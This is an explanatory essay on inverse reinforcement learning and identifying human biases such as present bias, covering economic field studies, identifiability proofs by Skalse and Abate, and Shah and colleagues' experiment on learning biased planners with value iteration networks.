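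The logistic row is directly relevant to inverse reinforcement learning. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that the exponential formula of Boltzmann rationality follows if each action's value receives a random shock from an extreme value distribution. With two actions, only the difference between the shocks affects the choice, and that difference has a logistic distribution. A designer who adds a β to the Boltzmann formula and fits it to completion times therefore assumes a logistic shape, which in this example gives the unbiased person a β of 0.76.

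More data of the same kind does not solve this. With 30 or 60 periods instead of five, the estimates stay well below 1. In a variant where the person really is naive with β = 0.9, the estimates move further from the truth as the number of periods grows. Knowing the mean and variance of the payoffs is not enough either. If the penalty is unobservable or the task is compulsory, then for any mean and variance, some payoff distribution makes the record consistent with a perfectly patient, unbiased person. Telling the explanations apart would require finer detail about the distribution, such as its skewness, and few observers have independent evidence of that.

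Martinez, Meier and Sprenger (2017), in *Procrastination in the Field*, estimated present bias from the filing dates of around 22,000 low-income taxpayers. They calculated when people who discount exponentially would have filed and compared this benchmark with actual filing. The gap was widest near the deadline, and they treated it as potential evidence of present bias. The published version reports that present bias fits the late rise in filing better, and adds tests on data not used for fitting. Those tests could have counted against present bias, so they are stronger evidence than a good fit alone. However, they still test the present-bias parameter β together with the assumed distribution of shocks. Heidhues and Strack note that the core estimates rely on logistic shocks, and that Martinez and colleagues later adapted their method to check other distributions.

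Heidhues and Strack stress that present bias may still be a major reason why people finish at the last minute. They object to inferring present bias from the finishing times alone.

### Telling present bias from ordinary impatience

Heidhues and Strack assume that the distribution of the random payoffs stays the same over time but leave its shape open. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) do roughly the reverse, assuming that the shape of the shocks is known and letting the rewards vary freely across states and periods. They prove that, for a sophisticated person, any pair of β and δ can reproduce any pattern of choices. Each pair does so with exactly one set of rewards once the reward of one reference action is fixed at zero. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, researchers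 in both fields often assume the discount factor in advance.

Abbring and colleagues then add exclusion restrictions, which are assumptions that an action brings the same immediate reward in two different states, even though its later consequences differ. Suppose two students face equally dull evenings of revision, but one has an exam next week that counts for more. If that student revises more, the difference can only come from how much weight the students give to the future.

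With two such restrictions, at most a finite number of (β, δ) pairs can fit the choices, except in some special cases. In principle, this is usually enough to identify both factors. In simulations, however, Abbring and colleagues find that the data determine the product βδ quite precisely but the separate factors poorly, because a choice between now and the next period depends only on the product. A person with β = 0.7 and δ = 1 gives the next period a weight of 0.7, and so does a person with β = 1 and δ = 0.7. They differ only in their trade-offs between later dates, which affect today's choice indirectly, through what each person expects to do later.

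An assistant needs to know β and δ separately. The person with δ = 0.7 is very impatient but consistent, and would make the same choice a week in advance, whereas the person with β = 0.7 would choose differently a week in advance and might be glad of some help. Abbring and colleagues conclude that researchers should look for these reversals directly, or for people's willingness to restrict their own future choices, instead of hoping that enough ordinary choices will separate β from δ.

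### What people would pay, and what they choose in advance

Heidhues and Strack show that present bias becomes easier to identify if the observer also knows what continuing with the task is worth to the person at each point. The observer could ask, for example, how much the person would pay to have someone else file their tax return immediately, with no hassle. If the person is waiting for an easier day, this value must drop quickly as the deadline approaches. A present-biased person may delay to the last minute even when the chance of an easier day hardly matters, so the value drops more slowly.

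Estimating β takes a lot of data. In the example with the uniform distribution, five periods leave every β from 0.82 to 1.28 possible, even when the observer knows the exact willingness to pay and correctly sets δ to 1. That range includes a noticeable present bias, no bias, and the opposite bias. Twenty periods give a tight estimate if the observer sets δ to 1, but otherwise a β of 0.84 still fits. Setting δ to 1 is reasonable when the periods are days, since few people care much less about next Wednesday than about next Tuesday, and evidence from elsewhere could support it. It would be a much stronger assumption over months or years.

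Choices made in advance test this more directly. In the opening example, the person with β = 0.7 plans to do the task on the first day and then changes their mind, while the person whose cost tomorrow really is 8.4 plans to wait all along. *Time-Inconsistency and Saving* reports a field experiment with low-income tax filers, who could put their refund into an account they could not draw on for some time. People favoured the early payment much more when they decided on the spot than in advance. The estimates over eight months were β = 0.34 and δ = 1.08, so when people decided on the spot, $100 in eight months' time counted as about $37. A δ above 1 means that people slightly preferred the later payment once both dates were in the future. Ordinary impatience cannot produce that, so the two parameters may also reflect some other motive.

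Money is also an awkward measure because people can borrow and save, so their choices may reflect interest rates more than patience. Reddinger (2024), in *Temptation*, used work instead. Workers divided about thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing once two days before the workday and again when the work was imminent. They showed more present bias when the consequence of the choice was certain than when it was risky. In a later version of the paper, Reddinger (2025) explains that if only immediate outcomes are certain, a person who likes certainty will look like a person who likes immediacy. An observer who leaves risk out of the model may therefore attribute too much to β, and a β measured on a task with a certain outcome may not apply to a task with an uncertain one.

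A reversal can also occur without present bias. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) presents a model in which a randomly varying discount rate produces the same choice reversals as a β below 1. Someone may also plan to do a task on Monday, learn that day that a friend is in town, and reasonably postpone it.

*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) describes an online field experiment designed to separate temptation from uncertainty in decisions about personal data. Participants made one decision during a survey and another later by email, and the researcher measured whether they preferred to commit in advance or keep their options open. The researcher treats a preference for commitment as a sign of present bias and a preference for flexibility as a sign of uncertainty about the future. This rule fits people who know about their own bias, but a naive person sees no need for commitment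 and may take the flexible option if it is free. The researcher would then mistake that person's bias for a response to uncertainty.

### Why a refusal to commit proves little

Suppose that in the 10-or-12 example, someone offers the day before to hold the person to doing the task on the first day, for an immediate fee of 1. A sophisticated person with β = 0.7 knows that without the offer they will delay and incur 12, which now counts as 8.4. Accepting totals 0.7 × 10 + 1 = 8, so they accept. A naive person with the same β expects to do the task on the first day anyway and sees no reason to pay. The unbiased person, for whom the second day really is easier, also declines, so the offer doesn't distinguish them from the naive person.

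If a person accepts the offer, that is good evidence of bias, at least within the quasi-hyperbolic model. A person who declines could still be either a naive procrastinator or someone enjoying the free time. An assistant that took every refusal at face value would also leave alone people who don't know they have a problem.

In the model of Heidhues and Strack, even a sophisticated, present-biased person never wants a shorter deadline, because each additional day might be an easy one. But *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment* found strong demand for self-imposed deadlines among students who had to complete tasks that took effort by a fixed date. Either the difficulty of the students' tasks was not drawn independently each day from one distribution, or deadlines help people in a way the model omits. The researchers estimated that present bias was relatively widespread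 among the students, and found a form of partial naivete. They also found that having several repeated tasks seemed to activate effective self-control, so the same student could look more or less biased depending on the assignment.

*Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) shows how poorly demand can match need, using a field experiment with around 4,500 customers at six branches of a pawn lender in Mexico City. The standard loan lasts three months and has no scheduled payments. Borrowers who do not repay in full lose the item they pawned, usually gold, along with any payments they have made. The researchers assigned some customers to this contract, required others to pay in three monthly instalments with a small fee for lateness, and let a third group choose between the two.

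Compulsory instalments cut the average cost of borrowing by 19% and the probability of default by 17.5%, but only 11% of the customers who had a choice chose instalments. The comparison between the groups shows that instalments would have saved those who declined them about 192 pesos on average, and the researchers found no sign that those who chose them had the most to gain. The savings remained after DiTraglia and colleagues allowed for travel costs, the personal value of the pawned items and the need to keep cash on hand. Impatience could explain the choices only with discount rates above 1,000%. An observer who inferred preferences from choices would still conclude that the other 89% valued flexibility more than the savings.

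The survey measure of present bias did not predict who chose instalments, although present bias is the obvious explanation. Other survey answers suggest overconfidence instead. Borrowers put their chance of recovering the pawned item at 92% on average, while 44% of loans under the standard contract ended in default. People who feel sure of repaying have little use for a tool that prevents default. The researchers favour this explanation but do not claim to have established it. They acknowledge that their measure of present bias has limitations and that overconfidence and present bias may be related.

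Low take-up of commitment contracts is common elsewhere. DiTraglia and colleagues cite a list of 14 studies of contracts with penalties, in which between 11% and 73% of people signed up, 22% on average. They also cite Sadoff and colleagues, who found that the people with the most time-inconsistent preferences were the least likely to ask for commitment. By contrast, Allcott and colleagues studied American payday borrowers who predicted their future borrowing to within 4 percentage points and were willing to pay for an incentive to borrow less. The incentive helped them less than they expected.

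Comparing the pawnshop borrowers' own forecasts with what happened distinguished them from people who simply like flexible loans. Such forecasts provide evidence about naivete that a record of actions does not contain. Researchers can also get this evidence from choices, by offering contracts whose payout depends on what the person does later. Someone who accepts a poor deal because they wrongly expect to go to the gym reveals a false belief about their own behaviour.

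### What stays open when the discounting is known

Even if an observer knows exactly how a person discounts, and whether the person is naive or sophisticated, behaviour in a single environment, however much of it is observed, generally does not contain enough information to work out the reward function and then calculate what the person would do without the bias. Skalse and Abate (2025) prove this in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

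Their running example is a gym. A person can buy a membership or go home, and after buying can exercise or go home. Exercising brings benefits one step later. Buying has a reward of −1, exercising −16, the benefits 30, and going home 0. The person discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward t steps away by 1 + t. At the start, buying and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home. After the person buys the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

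The person's behavior depends on how they handle this conflict. A naive person buys the membership and then goes home instead of exercising. A sophisticated person foresees this and never buys it. Skalse and Abate also define a "resolute" person, who sticks to the original plan and exercises.

Now compare the naive person's rewards with a different set:

| Action | Rewards in the gym example | Alternative rewards |
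|---|---|---|
| Buy the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercise | −16 | −1 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Go home | 0 | 0 |

With the alternative rewards, the person likes owning a membership, mildly dislikes exercise and gets nothing out of it afterwards. A naive hyperbolic discounter with these rewards values buying at 1 and exercising at −1, as before. The two people will therefore behave identically, and if they follow the Boltzmann formula, they will also make random mistakes equally often. Without discounting, however, the first person gains 14 by exercising after buying the membership (30 − 16), while the second loses 1. An assistant that knew the planner perfectly would still not know whether to encourage this person to exercise.

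Skalse and Abate show that, for any true reward function, another reward function produces the same behaviour under the person's own discounting but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. This holds for naive, sophisticated and resolute people, in nearly every environment where each episode ends after a limited number of steps. The exception is when both forms of discounting give the next step the same weight relative to the present. That weight is βδ with quasi-hyperbolic discounting and δ without the bias, so the exception never applies when an assistant wants to remove a person's present bias.

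The two explanations are hard to tell apart because of a version of the shaping ambiguity, in which rewards can move between earlier and later steps without changing behaviour. If the assistant discounted exactly as the person does, it would not matter which of these reward functions it used. The choice matters when the assistant tries to correct the person's bias, because the shifted rewards cancel only under the original discounting.

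Observing the person in a different environment could settle the gym case. Suppose somebody offers the benefits of exercise without the exercise, at a price. The person with the first set of rewards would pay a lot for that, while the person with the alternative rewards would pay nothing. But combining the two observations requires assuming that the person discounts the same way in both settings. There is reason to check that assumption before relying on it, because the present bias of Reddinger's workers changed with the certainty of the outcome.

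## What happened when a neural network was trained to learn the biases?

Earlier researchers had inferred rewards from several tasks at once, but not to find systematic biases. Shah and colleagues tested bias learning on simulated people whose goals and biases they had written themselves. They trained a neural network to reproduce each simulated person's behaviour, inferred the reward functions that best explained the behaviour under that network, and compared these with the true ones.

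### The assumptions they added

A network that can represent any planner could fit the behaviour while ignoring the reward function, like the indifferent planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a person plans the same way in sufficiently similar environments, so that one planner has to account for thousands of tasks. They call this a strong assumption. People may well plan alike in variations of one task, but they probably use different rules of thumb for different kinds of task, and so have different biases.

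The assumption is also hard to state exactly. Shah told Filan that he could not formalize it, because a planner with a separate rule for every environment is technically still one planner, and he needs the planner to be simple. In practice, the code uses a single network for all tasks, with a small penalty on large weights, and relies on neural networks' tendency to learn simple functions.

A negated planner still satisfies this assumption, so Shah and colleagues tried two ways of excluding it:

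- They assumed that the person is close to optimal (assumption 2a in the paper).
- They assumed that the observer knows the person's reward function in some of the tasks (assumption 2b).

Either is enough in principle. Someone who reliably picks the worst action is as far from optimal as possible, and an observer who knows that a person wants coffee can see whether they walk towards the cafe. (Whether anyone can know this about a real person is a separate problem.)

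Shah told Perry (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah*, that the near-optimality assumption could be more specific. People tend to choose well when an action's consequences are obvious to them, and less well as a task demands more computation. But a designer would then have to decide when consequences are obvious.

### How the two algorithms work

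The network imitates value iteration, a standard method for finding the best action in every state. Value iteration repeatedly applies this equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, the sum runs over all possible next states, and γ is the discount per step. The first pass starts from zero, so it gives only immediate rewards. Each later pass lets a reward influence decisions one step further away.

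A value iteration network performs a fixed number of these passes, ten in this experiment, with adjustable weights where the equation has known probabilities. Training can therefore produce a planner that misjudges how likely a move is to succeed. If f_θ is the network with weights θ, training looks for the lowest value of

Σᵢ L(f_θ(wᵢ, rᵢ), πᵢ)

Here wᵢ, rᵢ and πᵢ are the world model, reward function and observed policy in task i. The loss L is large when the network gives a low probability to the actions the person takes. Shah and colleagues could adjust the weights alone, the rewards alone, or both together.

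If the observer knows some of the rewards, the algorithm has two steps:

1. Adjust the weights until the network reproduces the person's behaviour in the tasks with known rewards.
2. Freeze the weights, and adjust the rewards in each remaining task until the network's policy matches the person's.

If the observer knows none of the rewards, the algorithm starts from an optimal planner instead:

1. Generate random environments and rewards, and compute the optimal policy for each with ordinary value iteration.
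2. Train the network to imitate these optimal policies, before it receives any data about the person.
3. Freeze the weights, and fit a first estimate of the rewards to the person's behaviour.
4. Adjust the weights and the rewards together to fit the behaviour better.

The second algorithm uses near-optimality only as a starting point, and nothing in step 4 penalises the network for moving away from it. Filan pointed out that the strength of such an assumption depends on how long training runs and how large each adjustment is, and suggested penalising the distance from the optimal weights. Shah replied that starting from optimality was the first approach he had thought of, and that a penalty seemed better because it would be easier to control. The assumption about how rational people are is therefore partly in the training schedule, where a reader of the code might overlook it.

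### The simulated people

Each task takes place on a 14×14 grid with walls and seven squares that have a reward, which can be negative. A person can move in four directions or stay put, and sometimes a move sends them sideways instead. At least half of the squares are free of walls, and every reward square can be reached from the start.

Shah and colleagues simulated six kinds of person by altering value iteration:

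- The optimal person plans perfectly.
- The naive person and the sophisticated person discount hyperbolically, like the two walkers near the donut shop.
- The myopic person plans only a few steps ahead and may never set out for the best reward.
- The overconfident person underestimates the chance of slipping and walks close to squares with negative rewards.
- The underconfident person overestimates that chance and takes long detours.

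Each kind of simulated person had two versions, one that always takes the action it considers best and a noisy one that follows the Boltzmann formula, for a total of twelve simulated people. For each person, the algorithms received 8,000 policies, each listing the person's choices in every state of one grid. The algorithm with known rewards received the true rewards for 7,000 of these policies and had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000. The algorithm with the optimal start received none of the true rewards, but it also trained on 7,000 simulated optimal policies. Shah and colleagues averaged all results over ten runs with different random seeds.

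To compare learning a planner with assuming one, the researchers trained the same network on simulated people who were either optimal or Boltzmann-rational, froze it, and used it to infer rewards. All four methods therefore suffered from the network's inaccuracies, and the differences between them came mainly from what the network had learned about people.

The score measures how useful the inferred rewards are. A perfect planner maximises the inferred reward function, and the score is the true reward it collects as a percentage of the maximum possible. If the best possible plan earns 10 and the plan based on the inferred rewards earns 8, the score is 80. Scores can be negative because some squares have negative rewards. Shah told Filan that the score depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward, although smaller rewards along the way also mattered. An algorithm could therefore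 score well without learning much about how the person would trade one reward for another.

### Most of the gain came from learning about noise

The last column below gives the averages that Shah and colleagues report. The other two columns average their results separately for the six noise-free people and the six noisy ones.

| How the network got its planner | Noise-free people | Noisy people | All twelve |
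|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes people are optimal | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Assumes people are Boltzmann-rational | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Learns from tasks with known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Learns jointly with rewards, from an optimal start | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Learns jointly with rewards, without that start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

On average, both learning algorithms beat both assumptions, as Shah and colleagues had predicted, but this does not show that the network learned systematic biases. For the noise-free people, assuming optimality did as well as learning from known rewards, even though five of the six were biased. Shah and colleagues suspect this is because a person who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, and a perfect planner can then find a route to it.

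Noise made a much larger difference. The network that assumed optimality scored 87.3 on the optimal person but only 8.5 on the same person with Boltzmann noise. It had not learned to treat odd steps as mistakes. Joint training from the optimal start raised the average for noisy people from 47.4 to 85.8, but added only 0.4 points for noise-free people.

A designer who knew only whether to expect noise from people could have assumed Boltzmann rationality when there was noise and optimality otherwise, and would have averaged 85.7. Joint training from the optimal start did only 0.7 points better. It usefully removed the need to know in advance whether people are noisy, but discovering noise was not the purpose of bias learning.

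The algorithm with known rewards beat the same designer by an average of 3.8 points. Nearly all of this advantage came from two of the twelve people, and its average advantage on the other ten was less than 0.1 points. It scored 98.5 on the noisy naive person, compared with 77.3 for assuming Boltzmann rationality, and 98.8 on the noisy sophisticated person, compared with 74.5. Joint training from the optimal start scored only 75.8 and 77.0 on these two people, so the network needed the known rewards to do well on them.

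These two cases are the experiment's best evidence that a network can learn a systematic bias, but the evidence is not entirely clear. Hyperbolic discounting shrinks the value of distant rewards, which makes choices under the Boltzmann formula more random, so the network may have learned the discounting, the extra randomness, or both.

The network also inferred rewards better from these two biased people than from the noisy person with no bias (91.4). *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example of how a bias can make behaviour more informative. A rational person avoids a hole whatever the nearby rewards are worth, so their route doesn't show which reward they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. An observer who knows about the optimism can learn from that choice, but one who assumes the person is rational may draw the wrong conclusion.

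Myopia damaged the inferences for noise-free people more than any other bias, and learning did not help with it. For the noise-free myopic person, assuming optimality scored 82.8, joint training from an optimal start scored 82.6, and learning from known rewards scored 81.0.

Shah told Filan that he had expected known rewards to help considerably more than the optimal start, because they give the network direct evidence about the biases, and that the small difference surprised him. Shah and colleagues attribute it to most of their simulated people being close to optimal. The optimal start was a good assumption for this group because the experimenters had chosen people whom it fitted.

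### What happened without the optimal start

When Shah and colleagues removed the optimal start, the average score fell from 86.4 to 2.6. The rewards were roughly symmetric around zero, so planning for a random reward function should also earn about zero, as Shah told Filan.

The network had not failed to fit the behaviour. Shah and colleagues also tested how well each learned planner and its rewards predicted a person's actions after they moved the walls but left the rewards in place. For the optimal person, the results were:

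| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training without the optimal start | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Joint training from the optimal start | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The exact planner uses a smoothed version of the value iteration equation instead of a network. With five actions to choose from, random guessing would be right 20% of the time, so the exact planner hardly predicted the person's actions at all, yet it recovered the rewards almost perfectly. (All the accuracies are fairly low partly because several actions are often equally good.)

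Joint training without the optimal start gave the best predictions for all twelve people. Engineers usually choose between models by testing their predictions on cases outside the training data, and here they would have chosen the method with the useless rewards. No one could have seen from the behaviour that the optimal start was needed, and Shah and colleagues saw it only because they knew the true rewards.

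Under the test, near-optimality therefore does not count as a removed assumption. No behaviour could have supported it, and the predictions in this experiment were evidence against it, but the inferred reward function was useless without it.

The scores also suggest that the network found a bad explanation in which the rewards hardly depended on the behaviour. The score was 2.6, plus or minus 3.7, for each of the twelve people, even though the people were very different. If the network had learned a negated planner, the rewards would have been the reverse of the truth and the scores would have been strongly negative. If some runs had found the right rewards and others the reverse, the average could have been near zero, but the runs would have differed enormously. The rewards may have stayed close to their random starting values while training fitted only the planner to the behaviour, which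 would make the network very similar to the indifferent planner. Shah and colleagues do not discuss this pattern.

A variant that alternated between training the planner and training the rewards did no better without the optimal start, averaging −3.9. With the optimal start, it scored 85.0, slightly below joint training.

### What the learned planner cost

Every method that used the network lost some reward because the network was only an approximate planner. The loss is clearest for the noise-free optimal person. The assumption of optimality was correct for this person, but the network that used it scored 87.3, while the exact planner scored 98.1.

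The ten passes may have been part of the problem, because they cannot carry information across the longest routes on a 14×14 grid, which take 26 steps from corner to corner even without walls. Shah recalled in the interview that a value iteration network can reproduce value iteration exactly only if it looks far enough ahead, and he thought his did not. He had already added a layer after working out the weights by hand and finding that the original design could not represent optimal planning.

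The published figures are slightly inconsistent. The main text reports scores of 86.9 and 86.2 for the two learning algorithms on the optimal person. Shah and colleagues define the second algorithm as joint training, which scores 88.5 in the appendix. The appendix lists 86.2 for a variant that alternates between the planner and the rewards. The 86.2 in the main text is probably a slip, and replacing it with 88.5 narrows the second algorithm's gap to the exact planner from 11.9 points to 9.6.

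Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from replacing an exact planner with a network is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases, but their results support this only for the noise-free people. The exact planner averaged 95.8 and beat both learning algorithms on all six of these people, although it modelled none of the five biases. For noisy people, it averaged only 48.1, against 92.5 for learning from known rewards and 85.8 for joint training from the optimal start. Over all twelve people it averaged 71.9, lower than either learning algorithm and lower even than the network that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

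The exact planner appears to have made the same mistake about noise as the network that assumed optimality. It scored 8.7 on the noisy optimal person, and that network scored 8.5. The 98.1 therefore reflects how well exact planning works when its assumption about the person is right, and the 71.9 reflects the loss from a wrong assumption.

A fairer comparison for bias learning would be an exact planner that allowed for Boltzmann noise where people were noisy. Shah told Filan that a designer willing to assume Boltzmann rationality would not need the network and would do better without it. That is plausible, but the published results do not include such a planner. They show that the network was a poor planner, but not whether learning biases would be worthwhile with a better one.

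### Would the result carry over to real people?

All the scores depend on a true reward function, which Shah and colleagues knew only because they had written it. They chose simulation partly for this reason and partly because large datasets are hard to collect from people. With a real person, an experimenter could measure how well each method predicts actions, but not how much of the true reward it earns. In this experiment, those two measures ranked the methods in nearly opposite orders for the optimal person.

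The simulated people also suited the method in other ways. Each had one stable bias that applied in every task, and their behaviour came from a modified form of value iteration, the algorithm that the network's structure imitated. Filan objected that many human biases involve false beliefs about the world, whereas the experiment put the bias in the planning. Shah answered that a planner could in principle distort an accurate model of the world and then plan with the distorted version, but he accepted that his network did not quite do this. The chances of slipping were the same in every environment, so the network could learn one distorted set of chances without learning how a person comes to misunderstand a new situation.

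Shah was cautious about the results before the paper appeared. He told Perry that they neither ruled the approach out nor showed that it deserved much more investment, and placed them "maybe more on the negative side". He did not think that IRL was bound to fail, since people infer each other's goals every day. He thought they do this by using their own way of thinking as a rough model of the other person's planner, and do worse when the other person comes from a different culture. The only such model the network started with was the optimal planner that the experimenters gave it.

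Two years later, Shah told Filan that he was "not at all convinced" the paper would matter for aligning artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-level abilities). He still thought that an AI system would have to account for human biases at some point, but he expected a helpful assistant to learn what people want mostly by other means. Watching one person's behaviour would reveal little about what makes a good city, so an assistant asked to design one could read about urban planning, survey future residents and check its plans with the person who asked.

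A later paper, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), infers how a person's attention is biased towards some objects and away from others. Its method combines deep reinforcement learning with a model of limited attention from cognitive science. Its test used synthetic behaviour in real driving scenes from a dataset published by the self-driving car company Waymo. These scenes are far more realistic than a 14×14 grid, but the designers had already decided to look for a bias in attention.

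## Do flexible architectures and weak priors leave fewer assumptions?

A designer who learns the planner from data does not have to name a bias in advance, but still has to choose a network, and that choice rules out some kinds of people before any data arrive. One example is the value iteration network that Shah and colleagues used, which is simple enough to inspect. *Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) introduced the design to help neural networks find routes on maps they had not seen before, and described it as "a flexible prior about the planning computation underlying the behavior".

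### What the network fixes before it sees any data

The network distinguishes only the states that its designer lists. In the experiment these were the squares of a grid, so the network predicts the same behaviour on a given square whatever the person did before reaching it. But many human values depend on the past, such as keeping a promise to meet a friend at the cafe. Some biases do too. Someone who falls for the sunk cost fallacy will wait longer for a table after a long walk. The network cannot record that one person was keeping a promise and another was making a mistake, so it can only average over such cases or change the reward of the cafe.

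Shah and colleagues also let the reward depend on the square but not on the action, which leaves out any dislike of effort. Suppose a shop one step away is worth 6 to a person, a shop eight steps away is worth 10, and the effort of each step subtracts 1. The person goes to the nearer shop because it is worth 5 after the walk and the farther one is worth only 2. Without rewards for actions, the network has to explain this choice another way, perhaps by inferring that the person prefers the nearer shop or plans only a few steps ahead. An assistant with a car that accepted the first explanation would drive the person to the wrong shop. The network could also give every square of street a reward of −1, but then standing in the street would get the same penalty as walking along it, and an assistant would have no reason to offer the person a bench.

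Each pass of the network sets the value of a square to the value of the best action there, which assumes that the person expects to act well later. A sophisticated person with present bias takes the detour around the donut shop because they foresee giving in, so they value the square next to the shop by what they expect to do there rather than by the best available action. The network has no step that computes this, so it must imitate the detour in some other way, such as through an exaggerated fear of slipping. This may not matter much in practice, because after training on known rewards, the network still did well at inferring the rewards of noisy sophisticated people.

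The built-in maximisation does not guarantee that the network will model people as even tending to get what they want. Before planning, the network converts the reward map it receives into an internal one. If training reverses the sign in that conversion, the network maximises the negative of the person's reward and reliably picks the worst action.

The network also treats movement as local and as the same everywhere. Tamar and colleagues restrict its input to the 3×3 patch around each square, and according to *Value Propagation Networks* (2018), this kind of network applies a single set of transition probabilities to the whole map. A single set can represent a person's underestimate of the risk of slipping on every square, but not a false belief that one particular bridge is closed. The rewards, unlike the transition weights, can differ from square to square, so training will tend to store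 the false belief as a dislike of the bridge. An assistant would then plan routes around the bridge when it should tell the person that the bridge is open.

The network allows every action in every state, which *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) identifies as a problem. It cannot mark a step into a wall as impossible, so it has to discourage the step with a low reward. Tamar and colleagues describe this solution as an internal reward that is high at the goal and negative near obstacles. The network therefore uses reward to represent both what an agent cannot do and what it does not want to do.

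Shah and colleagues put a small penalty (a scale of 0.0001) on the squared weights of the planner and no penalty on the rewards. When the planner and the rewards could explain a quirk of behaviour equally well, the penalty favours attributing it to the rewards. A person who always turns left at one corner out of habit will then appear to like something on the left. The penalty is too small to outweigh clear evidence. It does not help with negated planners, because changing a weight's sign does not change its square.

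### A weak prior still has to choose

A designer could fix each of these faults by making the network more general. The states could include the person's history, the rewards could depend on actions, and each bridge could have its own transition probabilities. Each change removes one way for the model to be wrong, but it also adds planner-reward pairs that fit the same behaviour. In the example of the two shops, the narrow model is wrong because it leaves out effort. The broad model includes effort, short-sightedness and a preference for the nearer shop, but the person's walk to the nearer shop is not evidence for any one of these over the others.

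As in the case of work and rest, when two planner-reward pairs predict behaviour equally well, the prior determines the odds between them. A weak prior, one that spreads probability evenly, can still favour one pair, because what counts as even depends on the scale. Suppose a person discounts hyperbolically and values a reward one day away at 1/(1 + k) of its full value. One designer treats all values of k from 0 to 4 as equally likely. This gives a 50% chance that k is above 2, which means the person values tomorrow's reward at less than a third of today's. Another designer treats all values of the discount 1/(1 + k) from 0.2 to 1 as equally likely. This prior is also flat and covers the same range of people, but it gives such a steep discount a chance of only about 17%, a third of the first designer's figure.

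In that example, the designers can at least see their priors and argue about them. With a neural network, the prior comes from the structure, the starting weights, the penalty, and the number and size of the training steps, and nobody writes down what these imply about people. This prior can have a very large effect, as the optimal start showed in the experiment.

### Accurate predictions without a reward function

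A model can predict behaviour accurately with a reward that nobody has, so good prediction does not guarantee that the model has separated what people want from their mistakes, even though both affect what people do. Tamar and colleagues write that the rewards and transitions their network uses internally are "not necessarily the true rewards and transitions in the task". These need only produce a plan that avoids the obstacles and reaches the goal. This is not a defect, since the network's purpose is to find routes.

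Other models don't use a reward. Peterson and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to predict people's choices between gambles, and Binz and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, Centaur, to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Suppose such a model correctly predicts that 70% of people will take a guaranteed £30 over an 80% chance of £45. Some of them may dislike risk, and others may treat 80% as if it were 60%. An assistant should respect the first group's preference and explain the odds to the second, but the prediction is 70% whichever reason people have. A researcher could fit the choices with one curve for how much people value money and another for how they distort probabilities, but that would mean deciding in advance that the first describes what people want and the second describes their mistakes.

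Even the strong assumption that an agent always chooses optimally does not let an observer predict its behaviour in every new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show this with an example about beliefs rather than wants. An AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also influences. They assume that it always chooses the treatment it expects to work best, and that its expectations are correct for the patients it has treated. They then construct two internal models that agree exactly on those patients but differ on new patients, whose blood pressure another drug holds at a fixed level. For the new patients, one model expects success rates of 20% and 80% from the two treatments, while the other expects 80% and 40%. The system's past behaviour does not reveal which model it uses, so an observer cannot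 tell which treatment it will choose.

### Which errors inverse reinforcement learning tolerates

If every model is wrong somewhere, models should be judged by how much harm their errors do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Shah and colleagues with pioneering learned models of behaviour and accept that these may be more accurate. However, they do not expect any model, learned or hand-written, to be free of misspecification, except possibly in very narrow domains.

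Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors about how rewards produce behaviour are harmless. In their framework, a person's true reward function R* produces behaviour g(R*), but the observer believes that rewards produce behaviour through a different function f. With unlimited data, the observer settles on some reward function R′ for which f(R′) = g(R*). The error is harmless if R′ is always equivalent to R*. The weaker kind of equivalence requires the two reward functions to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger kind requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The table gives their results for three standard models. The last, maximum causal entropy, assumes that people maximise their reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random.

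| What the observer assumes | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None, and even a correct model does not recover the ranking |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any error, provided the best action is still the most likely one in every state | Only a wrong noise level |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on the bonus |

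Boltzmann rationality tolerates many patterns of random error, but the condition in the middle column fails when a bias makes a worse action the most likely one. For example, it fails for a person who smokes nine days out of ten but would be better off abstaining. The guarantee therefore covers people whose mistakes are random, but not the systematic biases that bias learning is meant to find.

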